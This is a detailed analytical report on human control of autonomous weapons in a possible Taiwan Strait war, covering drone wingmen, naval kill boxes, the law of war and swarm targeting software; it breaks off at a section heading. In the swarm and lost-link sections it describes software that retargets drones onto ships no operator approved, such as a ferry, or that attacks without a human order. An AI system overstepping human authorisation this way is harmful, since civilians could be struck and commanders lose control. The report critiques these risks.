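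The Air Force is buying the mission software separately. Six companies may compete to supply it, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) won funding for a first six-month round, which ends about now. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. Because the Air Force owns the common architecture that the software must fit, it can move software from one aircraft to another. Anduril has already switched its jet between two companies' software in a single flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

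This arrangement affects who decides to fire, because much of what happens between a pilot's order and a launch depends on the software, and an update could change it without any visible change to the jet. Software can also fail. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California in April, and test flights stopped for about six weeks until General Atomics had a software fix.

The Navy and Marine Corps have their own programmes, according to IDGA's *The State of Collaborative Combat Aircraft Across the U.S. Services*. General Atomics is designing an aircraft that could operate from carriers, and in February the Marine Corps chose the company to test Marine equipment on a YFQ-42A. The Air Force's promise about weapons applies to its own programme, not to the Navy's or the Marine Corps's.

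### One missile shot, step by step

Suppose an F-22 pilot is flying east of Taiwan with two Furies some distance ahead.

The pilot tells the drones where to go and what to do there, such as patrol a block of airspace, but doesn't steer them. The pilot will probably assign these tasks on a tablet, since TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes plans to fit F-22s with tablet controls.

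The pilot leaves the flying to software, which turns the order into headings, heights and speeds and keeps the jets away from other aircraft. The software therefore affects what each jet can detect and shoot, since both depend on the jet's position.

When a sensor on a Fury, the F-22 or another platform detects an aircraft, it produces a track, a running record of the aircraft's position and heading. Someone then has to judge whether the track belongs to a Chinese fighter. Software would probably do part of that work by comparing radar data, radio emissions and any reply to an electronic identity check. The pilot might see little more than a symbol marked hostile. The pilot still decides whether to fire, but that decision depends on the symbol being correct. In 2003, a Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire but shot down a British Tornado after their system misidentified it.

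Next, the pilot orders an attack. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said in the July press release that a CCA can then carry out the launch sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". It could turn towards the target, wait until it was in range and release the missile without another command from the pilot.

White did not say what the parameters were, but they determine whether the pilot or the jet chooses the target. The jet is semi-autonomous if the pilot picks one aircraft and allows 30 seconds for the attack. If the pilot instead approves attacks on any fighter in a block of airspace for the next ten minutes, the jet chooses the target and needs the Pentagon's senior review. Only the first arrangement fits the promise in the same press release.

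Finally, the missile guides itself. An AMRAAM flies toward the target's predicted position, receives updates from the aircraft that launched it, and switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight. A shot from 60 km takes about a minute, and the pilot generally can't call the missile back.

How to divide functions between the pilot and AI is a design choice, and the U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance* examined alternatives.

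### What the tests have shown

The Fury fired its first AMRAAM in July 2026 over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's account, which Trevithick quotes, follows the sequence above. Anduril's Lattice software received a track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. The shot was "beyond-line-of-sight", so the operator did not need a direct radio path to the jet.

The Vengeance followed on 30 November, firing from an internal weapons bay, which the Fury lacks. Rogoway (2026) explains in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that carrying missiles inside makes a jet harder for radar to detect.

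In both tests the target was "digital", meaning that it existed only as data, so there was no aircraft to identify and nobody trying to hide. The shots are good evidence that the jets fire when ordered, but they provide almost none about whether the order would be aimed at the right aircraft. Turkey and Australia have fired missiles from similar drones at real flying targets.

The operator in July's live-missile test was probably on the ground. A fighter pilot first controlled a YFQ-44A in flight three months later (D'Urso 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In that test, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level" directives to a single YFQ-44A, whose software interpreted them and performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). None of these accounts describes a live shot ordered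 from a fighter's cockpit, which is how the aircraft are supposed to fight.

### How many can one pilot direct?

Estimates of the number of drones per pilot have ranged from one to more than five. The early vision was up to five, according to TWZ's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying*. In March 2023, General Mark Kelly, then in charge of the Air Force's fighter units, thought pilots should learn to work with one drone before getting two, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force originally arrived at its planning figure of 1,000 drones by assuming two for each of 500 fighters.

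By January 2025 the service had become more confident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports that Major General Joseph Kunkel, who ran its force design, said, based on tests and simulations, that one fighter could control more drones than officials had thought and that the drones could manage with simpler software. The number of drones per fighter is classified, so outsiders can't check whether the pilots in those simulations were judging targets or only sending drones to places.

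Published simulator research doesn't settle who decides when a CCA fires. In one experiment, pilots flew a next-generation fighter while supervising four CCAs, and reported about the same mental workload whether the four were alike or different. But few pilots are available for such studies, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed. Every pilot supervised four aircraft, so the comparison can't show whether four is too many. In an older study, nine former military pilots commanded several drones while flying their own aircraft in a virtual cockpit.

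That second job sets pilots apart from the operators in most fan-out studies. Suppose flying the F-22 takes 60% of a pilot's attention and each CCA takes 10%. The pilot can handle four CCAs. If a Chinese missile is approaching and flying the F-22 takes 90%, the pilot can handle only one. These figures are invented, but with real ones the pilot would probably still have the least attention to spare when the drones are most likely to need a decision.

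### Over the Western Pacific

Distance is the first difficulty. The American air base at Kadena, in Japan, is about 640 km from Taipei, and Guam is about 2,700 km away. In 2025 the Air Force listed the combat radius of the F-22 as 590 nautical miles (1,090 km) and that of the CCAs as more than 700 nautical miles (1,300 km). Both could reach the strait from Kadena and return, but they would need to refuel if they flew from Guam.

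Kadena is well within range of Chinese missiles, so some of the aircraft would have to use other bases. Airmen have practised operating the Fury from dispersed sites, an approach the Air Force calls Agile Combat Employment. If a base were hit, a pilot and their assigned CCAs might take off from different places and have to find each other in the air. According to its *Collaborative combat aircraft* news page, the Air Force took an F-15EX to Kadena in July to test teaming with an MQ-28, a Boeing drone built in Australia.

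Fighters from more distant bases would need tankers, which are large, slow and easy to find on radar. China has air-to-air missiles with ranges of several hundred kilometres, and analysts think it wants them partly to shoot at tankers. It wouldn't have to hit many to affect the fighters. If the threat pushed the tankers a few hundred kilometres east, the F-22 would have to leave earlier, perhaps while the CCAs still had fuel and missiles. The CCAs would then have no pilot nearby, even if China had jammed nothing and caused no casualties.

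Jamming is less of a problem when the CCA is close to the pilot. If the pilot is 40 km from a CCA and an equally powerful Chinese jammer is 200 km from it, the pilot's signal arrives 25 times as strong. But CCAs are meant to fly ahead of the pilot into danger. If the CCA is 80 km from the pilot and 40 km from the jammer, the jammer's signal is four times as strong as the pilot's. The pilot of a stealthy fighter such as the F-22 may also choose to break contact, since any transmission could help the enemy find the aircraft.

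Satellites could replace the direct link. In May 2026 General Atomics had an F-35 control an MQ-20, one of the company's older drones, through a low-orbit satellite link, according to MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*. China could try to jam that link too, but it would have to cover a large area of sky.

The pilot may also be shot down. Another pilot could take over the drones, which looks manageable when teams are small. If four F-22s have two CCAs each and one F-22 is lost, the three remaining pilots share eight. With five CCAs each, they would share 20, or nearly seven per pilot, just after losing a colleague.

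Someone on the ground or in a larger aircraft could take over instead. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* considers whether they would be better placed to command CCAs from the start. Staff in a command centre don't have to fly their own aircraft under fire. But they depend on long-distance links, so moving the decision there gives up most of the advantage of having a pilot close by.

### When contact ends

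The July press release does not discuss lost links, but its wording still limits what the jets could do with their weapons, if the Air Force means it literally.

| What the CCA does after losing contact | Main difficulty | Does it fit the Air Force's promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws | China could drive CCAs away with jammers alone | Yes |
| Defends itself by turning, jamming or releasing decoys | It may not be enough to survive | Yes |
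| Defends itself by firing | It may mistake a friendly aircraft for an attacker | No, because no person ordered the shot |
| Finishes an attack that the pilot ordered | It must be sure it still has the same target | Probably, within the pilot's limits |
| Continues to scout | It can't report what it finds until contact returns | Yes |
| Continues to hunt for new targets | It chooses whom to attack | No |

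One part of the promise fails in every row, because an operator who can't reach the aircraft does not have command of it "at all times". The sensible interpretation is that the operator's earlier orders still bind the aircraft, so the launch parameters matter again. If the order covered one target for 30 seconds, a CCA that loses contact has at most 30 seconds to finish. A fighter at 950 km/h covers about 8 km in that time, so a good radar could probably keep tracking the same fighter. If the order had no time limit, the CCA could be chasing a target that the operator now knows is friendly.

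Firing in self-defence is the hardest case. A CCA that could shoot back while out of contact would need the senior review, because no operator could stop it. But it would be hard to justify to a commander the loss of a $30 million jet because it had to have permission to fire, and the temptation to allow self-defence would grow with each loss.

### Is there time to decide?

One argument for keeping the firing decision with the pilot is that the Air Force has little reason to move it. Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* argues that uncrewed aircraft are still far from replacing pilots and that Collaborative Combat Aircraft exist to help them. The pilot has few shots to approve. Friendly fighters, and perhaps airliners trying to get away, would be in the same airspace. A mistake could kill the pilot who gave the order, which gives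 the pilot a stronger incentive to check than anyone in a control room has.

Critics can point to the Air Force's own descriptions of CCAs. Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) reports that the jets are supposed to work without continuous supervision while operators set objectives and "engagement parameters". It also cites the Congressional Research Service's observation that the jets may adapt to changes in battle faster than people can. If so, pilots must either slow the jets down to check the software's recommendations or approve them unchecked.

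The time a pilot has to decide depends on when the target appears. Suppose a CCA and a Chinese fighter fly toward each other at 950 km/h each, closing the gap by about 32 km a minute, and the best range to fire from is 60 km. If a sensor identifies the fighter at 120 km, the pilot has almost two minutes, enough to look at the track, check with another aircraft and say no. With four targets at once, the pilot has 28 seconds for each. If a stealthy fighter first shows up at 70 km, the pilot has 19 seconds and may be busy with something else the whole time.

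So the pilot's authority seems real when an attack is foreseeable, but limited when it is sudden. The true detection and missile ranges are classified, and better sensors would allow more time. Pilots would know about this limit before takeoff. If a fight leaves 19 seconds for a decision, the obvious solution is to decide earlier, by giving the jets wider parameters on the way in.

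## Is approving an area before launch still human control?

Approving an area can be a real decision about whom to attack if what the commander knew at launch is still true when the drones strike. That is plausible for a small area around a landing fleet, approved for one hour after most civilian ships have fled, but much less so for a drone boat that searches a shipping lane half a day after leaving port.

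### The case for deciding early

The best defence of the plans is that a commander can decide everything that matters before launch. The order specifies a tested weapon, a bounded area, a fixed period and a class of target. If everything the weapon could hit under that order is a lawful target, the commander has already decided to attack those targets and doesn't need a radio link to confirm the decision. Similarly, a gunner can't call back a shell but is still considered in control of the gun.

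The decision made before launch may even be the more careful one, because officers at a headquarters have time to argue about it, while an approver in a control room may have only a minute. In a 2015 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, suggested conditions for "meaningful human control", none of which requires contact with the weapon after launch. People must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to ensure that the attack is lawful. They must also be properly trained, and engineers must have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it effectively.

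The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty to restrict such weapons, but it accepts part of this argument. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must judge at activation whether the attack is lawful. But the judgement must cover every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time until it switches off.

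A commander who approves a box before launch needs to know about every vessel that could sail into it while it is open. A ship at 15 knots covers 28 km in an hour, so for a one-hour box the commander needs to know about every vessel within 28 km of its edges. For a six-hour box the distance is 167 km, nearly the width of the strait.

### Mines, torpedoes and missiles

For more than a century, navies have used weapons that attack without a further order, so a drone that searches for targets is not entirely new. The table compares it with older weapons, using typical figures.

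| Weapon | What people settle before it acts alone | How long it acts alone | How it differs from a searching drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moored or seabed mine | The place, and sometimes the kind of ship that sets it off | Weeks or months | It stays put, so ships can avoid it |
| Homing torpedo | Usually one ship that the crew has tracked | Up to about half an hour | It searches a small area, and some crews can steer it by wire |
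| Encapsulated torpedo mine | The place, and the sound of a hostile submarine | Months | It attacks a class with almost no civilian members |
| Anti-ship missile with an active seeker | A ship or group, and its expected position | Minutes | The target has little time to move |
| Drone boat in a kill box | The area, period and class of target | Possibly more than 13 hours | |

Mines are the strongest precedent for letting a weapon operate unattended, but states have accepted limits on them. Both sides used mines so freely in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 that governments agreed on a treaty in 1907 to protect merchant shipping. Under the rules that grew out of that treaty, a free-floating mine must become harmless within an hour after its user loses control of it. A torpedo only has to sink or become harmless at the end of its run.

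Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, ask whether an autonomous craft that carries explosives is legally a warship, a torpedo or a mine, and find no settled answer. The classification could matter a great deal for the boats that Pettyjohn and Campbell want to send on voyages of up to 750 km. If the one-hour rule applied, a boat that lost contact soon after launch would have to disarm itself within about 56 km. If the boat were classed as a torpedo, it could keep searching until its run ended, but Nasu and Letts note that it is unclear when a self-steering craft's run ends.

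The closest precedent is CAPTOR, an American mine that held a torpedo in a capsule and released it on detecting the sound of a hostile submarine. Like a drone waiting on the seabed, it selected and attacked a target without being in contact with anyone. But nearly every submarine belongs to a navy, so a mistake was unlikely to kill civilians. A similar device that attacked surface ships in a busy strait would be far more dangerous to civilians, even though a person would have just as much control over it. Nasu and Letts conclude that using an autonomous craft to watch lanes shared by civilian vessels and enemy warships would be unlawful if the craft can't limit its attacks to lawful targets.

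An anti-ship missile with an active seeker (its own radar) takes about 13 minutes to fly 200 km at 900 km/h, and a ship at 15 knots moves some 6 km in that time. Even in such a short flight, seekers sometimes lock on to the wrong target. In December 1988, a US Navy jet fired a Harpoon missile with a dummy warhead in an exercise off Hawaii. The missile locked on to an Indian merchant ship, the Jag Vivek, and killed a sailor. The Navy had warned shipping to stay away, but the warning had not reached the ship. A drone that searches for hours has many more chances to lock on to the wrong target.

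### What the law requires of an attacker

International law forbids attacks on civilians and civilian ships, a rule known as distinction. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check their targets and must cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

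The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) is the usual reference for war at sea. It is not binding, although experts and officials from 24 countries helped to draft it, according to the ICRC. An article in Defense One (2023) argued that parts of it do not reflect actual law and that it does not provide for uncrewed warships. Fink (2025) writes that a newer guide, the Newport Manual, differs from it on several subjects, including attacks on passenger vessels.

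A commander can deal with much of this before launch, but some duties depend on what happens later. The San Remo Manual exempts ships that have surrendered from attack. A crew traditionally signals surrender by lowering its flag or stopping its engines. But a landing ship also stops to unload, and a drone with only a radar would not detect the difference. Missiles can't recognise surrender either, but few crews will surrender during a missile's 13-minute flight, while some quite likely would during a drone's six-hour search among burning ships.

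Hospital ships are also exempt from attack. They are painted white with large red crosses, which a camera might recognise by day, but a radar that locks on to any ship would not. If a hospital ship misuses its status, the attacker must warn it and normally give it time to stop, which a drone out of contact can't do. Small rescue boats, lifeboats and local fishing boats are protected too, and after the first hits the rescue boats would be heading towards the drones' targets.

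Neutral merchant ships may become targets if they carry military supplies for China, but the attacker should warn them first if circumstances permit. The manual states that the same law applies inside and outside any zone that a country at war declares, so these rules still apply inside a kill box.

The hardest duty to reconcile with early approval is the duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. A defender of the plans can reply that nothing becomes apparent if nobody is in contact with the drone, and that the law requires only what is feasible. The ICRC says that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own, and that commanders may have to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene when using one is feasible. By this reasoning, the same type of searching drone could be lawful 60 km out, where jamming leaves no alternative, but unlawful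 off a beach, where a pilot could have steered another drone to the target.

### Who else would be in the strait?

CSIS estimated in 2024 that more than a fifth of the world's maritime trade by value passed through the strait in 2022. Much of that traffic would probably leave if war looked likely, but other civilian vessels would stay or arrive. Taiwan had about 827,000 foreign residents in August 2023, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and some would try to get out by sea. Taiwan's two largest ports face the strait.

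Fishing boats would be harder to clear. China had 200,000 fishing vessels in all its waters, according to The Diplomat's *China's Maritime Militia Upends Rules on Naval Warfare* (2015). Some belong to the maritime militia, whose crews get military training. In 2008, militia boats delivered ammunition and fuel to two Chinese warships. *Which ships will be combatants in the Taiwan Strait?* (Haddick, 2022) argues that hundreds of small fishing boats could become lawful targets by helping to hide the invasion fleet from sensors, but these boats may look exactly like those that are catching fish.

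The ferries are the most difficult case. Reuters (2025) found, using ship tracking and satellite images, that China rehearsed landings with civilian ferries and cargo ships in the summer of 2025. China had 31 ocean-going vehicle ferries in 2015, according to Asia Times. A merchant ship is a lawful target if it carries troops or sails in convoy with enemy warships. USINDOPACOM's *The Use of Roll-On / Roll-Off (RORO) Ferries in Military Operations*, a paper by the US command's lawyers, notes that the PLA has not painted the ferries it uses grey or otherwise distinguished them from ordinary ones. The lawyers think this helps China deter attacks, because opponents who respect the law may hesitate to fire.

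A ferry heading for a landing beach among warships is easy to classify. On the way back, it would probably still be a lawful target if it were empty and returning for more troops, but it would not be if it were full of civilians leaving Taiwan. An officer might learn which from intelligence, but a drone's camera would show the same hull in both cases. Tracking signals may not help, since Chinese ships sometimes switch them off or send false positions, according to Army Recognition.

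China could also use merchant ships in ways that make all of them look suspicious. War on the Rocks describes missiles that fit inside ordinary shipping containers. An analyst quoted by the Taipei Times (2026) thought ships carrying them would be fairly easy to defeat once they fired, and was more worried about ships under false flags. Launching an attack while pretending to be a civilian ship is perfidy, a war crime, but after such an attack, real merchant ships could still be mistaken for attackers.

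### How many targets would be mistakes?

Even accurate software makes many mistakes if most of the ships it examines are civilian. Suppose 1,000 vessels pass through the kill boxes and 100 of them are military, counting ferries that carry troops. If the software finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900, it marks 95 military vessels and 18 civilian ones, so 16% of the ships it marks are civilian. If it wrongly flags 5% of the civilian vessels, it marks 45 of them, and the civilian share rises to 32%. All of these inputs are assumptions.

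The share of *hits* on the wrong ships could be much higher, because merchant ships have no defences. In the earlier example of 10,000 launches, the fleet stopped 85% of the drones that had picked out a real ship, and 70% of the rest hit. If one drone attacks each marked ship, the 95 military ships would take about ten hits and the 18 civilian ships nearly 13, so more than half of the hits would be on civilian ships. The real share might be lower, because the fleet's guns and jammers would protect some civilian ships nearby.

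Commanders can reduce the number of errors by clearing civilian traffic, closing the box sooner or narrowing the class of target. The table assumes that the software finds 95% of military vessels and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, unless a row gives other rates. Rows with an open period also assume that 30 more civilian vessels enter the box every hour.

| Situation | Military vessels | Civilian vessels | Marked correctly | Marked wrongly | Share of errors |
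|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 | 900 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 5% false alarms | 100 | 900 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| Nine in ten civilian vessels have left | 100 | 90 | 95 | 1.8 | 2% |
| The same, with the box open for 2 hours | 100 | 150 | 95 | 3 | 3% |
| The same, with the box open for 12 hours | 100 | 450 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| Only large landing ships are targets (80% found, 0.2% false alarms) | 20 of the 100 | 900 | 16 | 1.8 | 10% |
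| Most of the fleet has moved on | 10 | 900 | 9.5 | 18 | 65% |

Clearing civilian traffic has the largest effect. Haddick suggests a notice to mariners warning civilian ships to stay out. Such a warning zone gives nobody a new right to attack, but an attacker may treat a ship that ignores the warning as more suspicious, according to Practice Source (2025). The San Remo Manual calls for publicly announcing a zone's location and duration, which could help China avoid it. Commanders could avoid this problem by announcing a large danger zone and keeping the smaller kill boxes inside it secret.

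Clearing the area may help less than this result suggests, though. The first vessels to leave would probably be large merchant ships, which software can most easily recognise as civilian. If the 90 that stay are mostly ferries and fishing boats, and the software wrongly flags 20% of them, it again makes 18 errors.

A shorter period lets fewer new vessels into the box and gives each drone fewer chances to misjudge the same vessel. If a circling drone examined all 900 civilian vessels ten times, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm each time, it would flag about 165 of them at least once. Software could require two matches before an attack, but that wouldn't help much with a ferry that looks like a troop carrier every time. Other drones with the same software would probably make the same mistake. A box that stays open after the fleet has moved on has the worst result in the table,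 because nearly everything left in it is civilian.

Narrowing the class of target has limited benefits. If the drones may attack only large landing ships, the number of civilian vessels marked as targets falls from 18 to about two, but these errors still make up 10% of all targets because the number of correct targets falls sharply too. The drones would also leave 84 of the 100 military vessels alone, a serious drawback for a defender who may have only hours to stop a landing.

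### Should the law require more?

The ICRC wants to prohibit only some autonomous weapons, as one of its experts stressed to Al-Monitor (2026). These are weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks, and only where there are no civilians. Users would have to limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes. If feasible, a person would have to be able to intervene. Otherwise, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disarm itself. Drones that hunt landing ships in a cleared area might meet these conditions. A drone whose radar locks on to any ship would not, nor would a ground vehicle that fires on its own at soldiers on the beach.

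In 2026 a provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature was removed from the draft text that governments were discussing. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks governments to restore the limit and gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to ordinary use before the strike.

The best reply to the ICRC is that China could protect its soldiers by putting more of them on ferries, since under the ICRC's limit a searching drone would have to spare a ferry full of troops. But the limit would apply only to weapons that choose their own targets, so people could still select ferries as targets for missiles or piloted drones. Doing so seems manageable if the ferries follow the first wave, as Army Recognition expects, but harder if China's modified ferries arrive with it.

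The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots goes further in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, calling for new law to guarantee human control over the use of force. Part of its case applies even if every drone hits a warship, because a person who approves an area never looks at the particular ship whose crew will die.

The same is true of naval mines, which remain lawful. This is the strongest answer to the campaigners. If a treaty banned drones that search for targets but not mines, Taiwan might have to rely on mines, which are cruder. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued in 2018 that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That could well be true when a drone with a good camera replaces a simple mine, but it is less likely when a drone replaces a pilot who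 has a working video link.

No treaty will settle the argument soon. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate binding rules because of opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will decide later whether to make it binding. The campaign objected that this delays a ban on weapons that target people, while the conference's Swiss chair called it a significant step forward.

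Until then, existing law applies, and some lawyers think it is enough. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that an autonomous weapon is not unlawful merely because it can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, since some battlefields have no civilians on them. His examples were a tank formation in a remote desert and warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. The argument is sound, but the warship example doesn't fit the Taiwan Strait, which is itself a shipping route.

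Horowitz and Scharre's conditions are also hard to meet there, because a commander's information about the shipping gets older every minute after launch. Commanders can close a kill box before the information is badly out of date, but they have much less influence over whether civilian ships leave the strait. That depends on the ships' owners and, for the ferries and fishing boats, on China.

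## What changes when software assigns targets for a whole swarm?

When software assigns targets for a swarm, an operator can approve an attack on one ship and the drones can end up hitting another. This can happen without any malfunction, if the software reassigns targets after the fleet shoots down some of the drones. Errors also spread further, because a wrong label that would once have misled a single crew can now reach every drone.

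### From sensor reports to targets

Orchestration software combines sensor data and assigns tasks or targets to many weapons. It first has to work out how many ships there are. Suppose a coastal radar detects a ship and, a minute later, a drone's camera detects one 500 metres away. A ship at 15 knots covers about 460 metres in a minute, so this could be one ship or two. The software could leave a ship off the map by treating two as one, or send some drones to attack empty sea by treating one as two.

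Next the software estimates what each ship is, and it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose one vessel in ten is a landing ship, and a sensor is nine times as likely to report "landing ship" for a landing ship as for any other vessel. One drone's report raises the chance from 10% to 50%, and an independent report from a second drone raises it to 90%. But if the second drone only relayed the first drone's report, the chance is still 50%. Unless the software tracks where each report came from, it will show the operator a 90% chance based on two sources.

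The software then ranks the ships by values that somebody chose, perhaps months earlier, and matches drones to them. A simple version looks for the assignment with the highest score:

**score = total, over all ships, of (value of the ship × chance that the drones sent to it will stop it)**

Six drones can be assigned to three ships in 729 ways, and a computer can check them all instantly. For a thousand drones and a hundred ships, the number of ways has 2,001 digits. Software can't check them all, so it picks a good assignment that may not be the best, and an officer approving the plan has no practical way to tell how good it is.

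Central assignment also prevents waste. If six drones each picked one of three ships at random, they would leave at least one ship untargeted about a quarter of the time. The software recalculates all the assignments whenever a ship sinks, a new one appears or a drone stops reporting.

### Three ships and six drones

Suppose an operator sends six drones, in pairs, into an area with a destroyer, a landing ship and a ferry. The destroyer's guns can stop two drones but would struggle to stop four. The ferry has no guns. All the values and chances in the table are invented.

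| Ship | Value | Chance that two drones stop it | Chance that four drones stop it | Drones at first | Drones after two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | 10 | 5% | 60% | 4 | 0 |
| Landing ship | 8 | 60% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Ferry | 5 | 80% | 90% | 0 | 2 |

The best plan sends four drones at the destroyer and two at the landing ship, for a score of 6 + 4.8 = 10.8. The operator looks at both ships and approves. Then the destroyer shoots down two of the four drones attacking it. The remaining two would add only 0.5 to the score by continuing toward the destroyer, but would add 4 by attacking the ferry, so the software sends them to the ferry.

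The software made the ferry a target because it was easy to hit. The operator did not choose it and may never have looked at it. The ferry could be carrying tanks, or people trying to leave Taiwan.

Designers can prevent this by letting the software move drones only between ships that a person has approved. The spare pair would then join the attack on the landing ship, and the expected score after the losses would be 6.4 instead of 8.8, or 27% lower. A commander could reasonably accept a lower score to keep the operator's choice, though it would be harder to accept in a battle that was going badly. The drones could also send the decision about the ferry to the operator, if they had a link and enough fuel to wait.

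Jamming complicates the example because software that loses contact with a drone can't determine whether the enemy has destroyed it. If the enemy had only jammed the two "lost" drones, those two would still be flying at the destroyer, but the pair that could have helped them would have turned away.

### Maven, Lattice and a contest

The US military's best-known software of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have AI search drone video for objects. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using the system in exercises could do targeting work with about 20 people that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, each of the 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision.

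In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a more secure place in the budget. But Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS point out in *Defining Autonomy* that its designers built it for intelligence and targeting. It doesn't plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones in real time, so it helps more with finding and ranking ships than with moving drones between them.

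Anduril's Lattice works closer to the weapons. Just Security notes that Anduril advertises whole teams of Altius drones connected through it "under the command of a single human operator". AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has its own software, AV_Halo COMMAND. Bondar and Mande complain that each manufacturer solves the problem only for its own drones, although Anduril sells tools for connecting other companies' equipment. If Altius and Switchblade crews attacked the same fleet with unconnected software, both might aim at the same landing ship.

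Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now tracks about 400 types of drone.

The Pentagon's $100 million contest for "Orchestrator" software is meant to close this gap. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted operators to give orders in plain language. In the January announcement from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026), which helps to run the contest, he also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

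However, an order in plain language can leave decisions unstated. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a sample order from the contest guidance that tells vehicles to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A soldier would understand that order, but somebody must still have decided what counts as a threat and whether the vehicles may attack it without human approval.

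The guidance deals well with lost links. It requires the software to cope with patchy connections and to show operators the true state of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who cancels an attack shouldn't see "cancelled" on the screen if the drone never received the message.

DroneDJ reported that the contest's later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination". Neither phrase makes clear who approves an attack. In November 2026, Max Strasiser said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

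A related test shows how easily the human's role can become unclear. On 8 January the Pentagon had one lead drone and three attack drones strike three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts could be true if the drone found the tanks and the operator chose which to strike. But if the drone chose them, the swarm was autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, and a viewer who saw only the video would think it was autonomous.

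### Is the software itself a weapon?

In the ferry example, software ashore selects the targets, and each drone flies to the ship it has been given. Bondar and Mande argue from cases like this that the software should count as an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 defines such a weapon by what it does, and orchestration software will soon be able to select and engage targets without an operator. The definition they propose would therefore cover any agent that does this, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

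They urge the United States to build this software quickly, partly because Russia is already learning from autonomous drones in Ukraine. They also urge it to test how the software fails before giving it more autonomy.

One could object that the new definition is unnecessary. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as including the related equipment it needs to work, so reviewers could already examine a swarm together with its software. That would probably work for software sold with one drone, but it would work less well for a shared system such as Maven, which serves many weapons and is not part of any of their programmes.

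The proposal may also be too broad. Bondar and Mande write elsewhere that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to a launch site, and three senior officials couldn't carefully review every program like that. The narrower definition avoids this problem, but it leaves out software that recommends targets to a person who approves nearly all of them.

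An article in War on the Rocks puts the emphasis on the commander, arguing that human judgement lies in authorising force before a weapon is used. It adds that talk of a human "loop" implies constant oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. On this view, it hardly matters which computer assigns a drone to a ship. The argument is convincing if the commander authorised attacks on ferries, but much less so if the approved plan included none.

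Automatic target assignment is not new either. Michael Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The US Navy's Aegis system, in service since 1983, tracks and ranks approaching missiles, and in its most automatic mode it can fire at them by itself. But that mode is for defending a ship against things flying at it, while a swarm hunting in a shipping lane could mistakenly attack many more innocent targets.

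Just Security favours updating the directive's definitions over replacing them, but accepts that autonomy may eventually be more a property of a network of platforms than of any one weapon. The best compromise may be to review the software whenever it can give a weapon a target that no person has approved. This rule would require a review in the case of the ferry but not the fuel deliveries.

### One mistake in every drone

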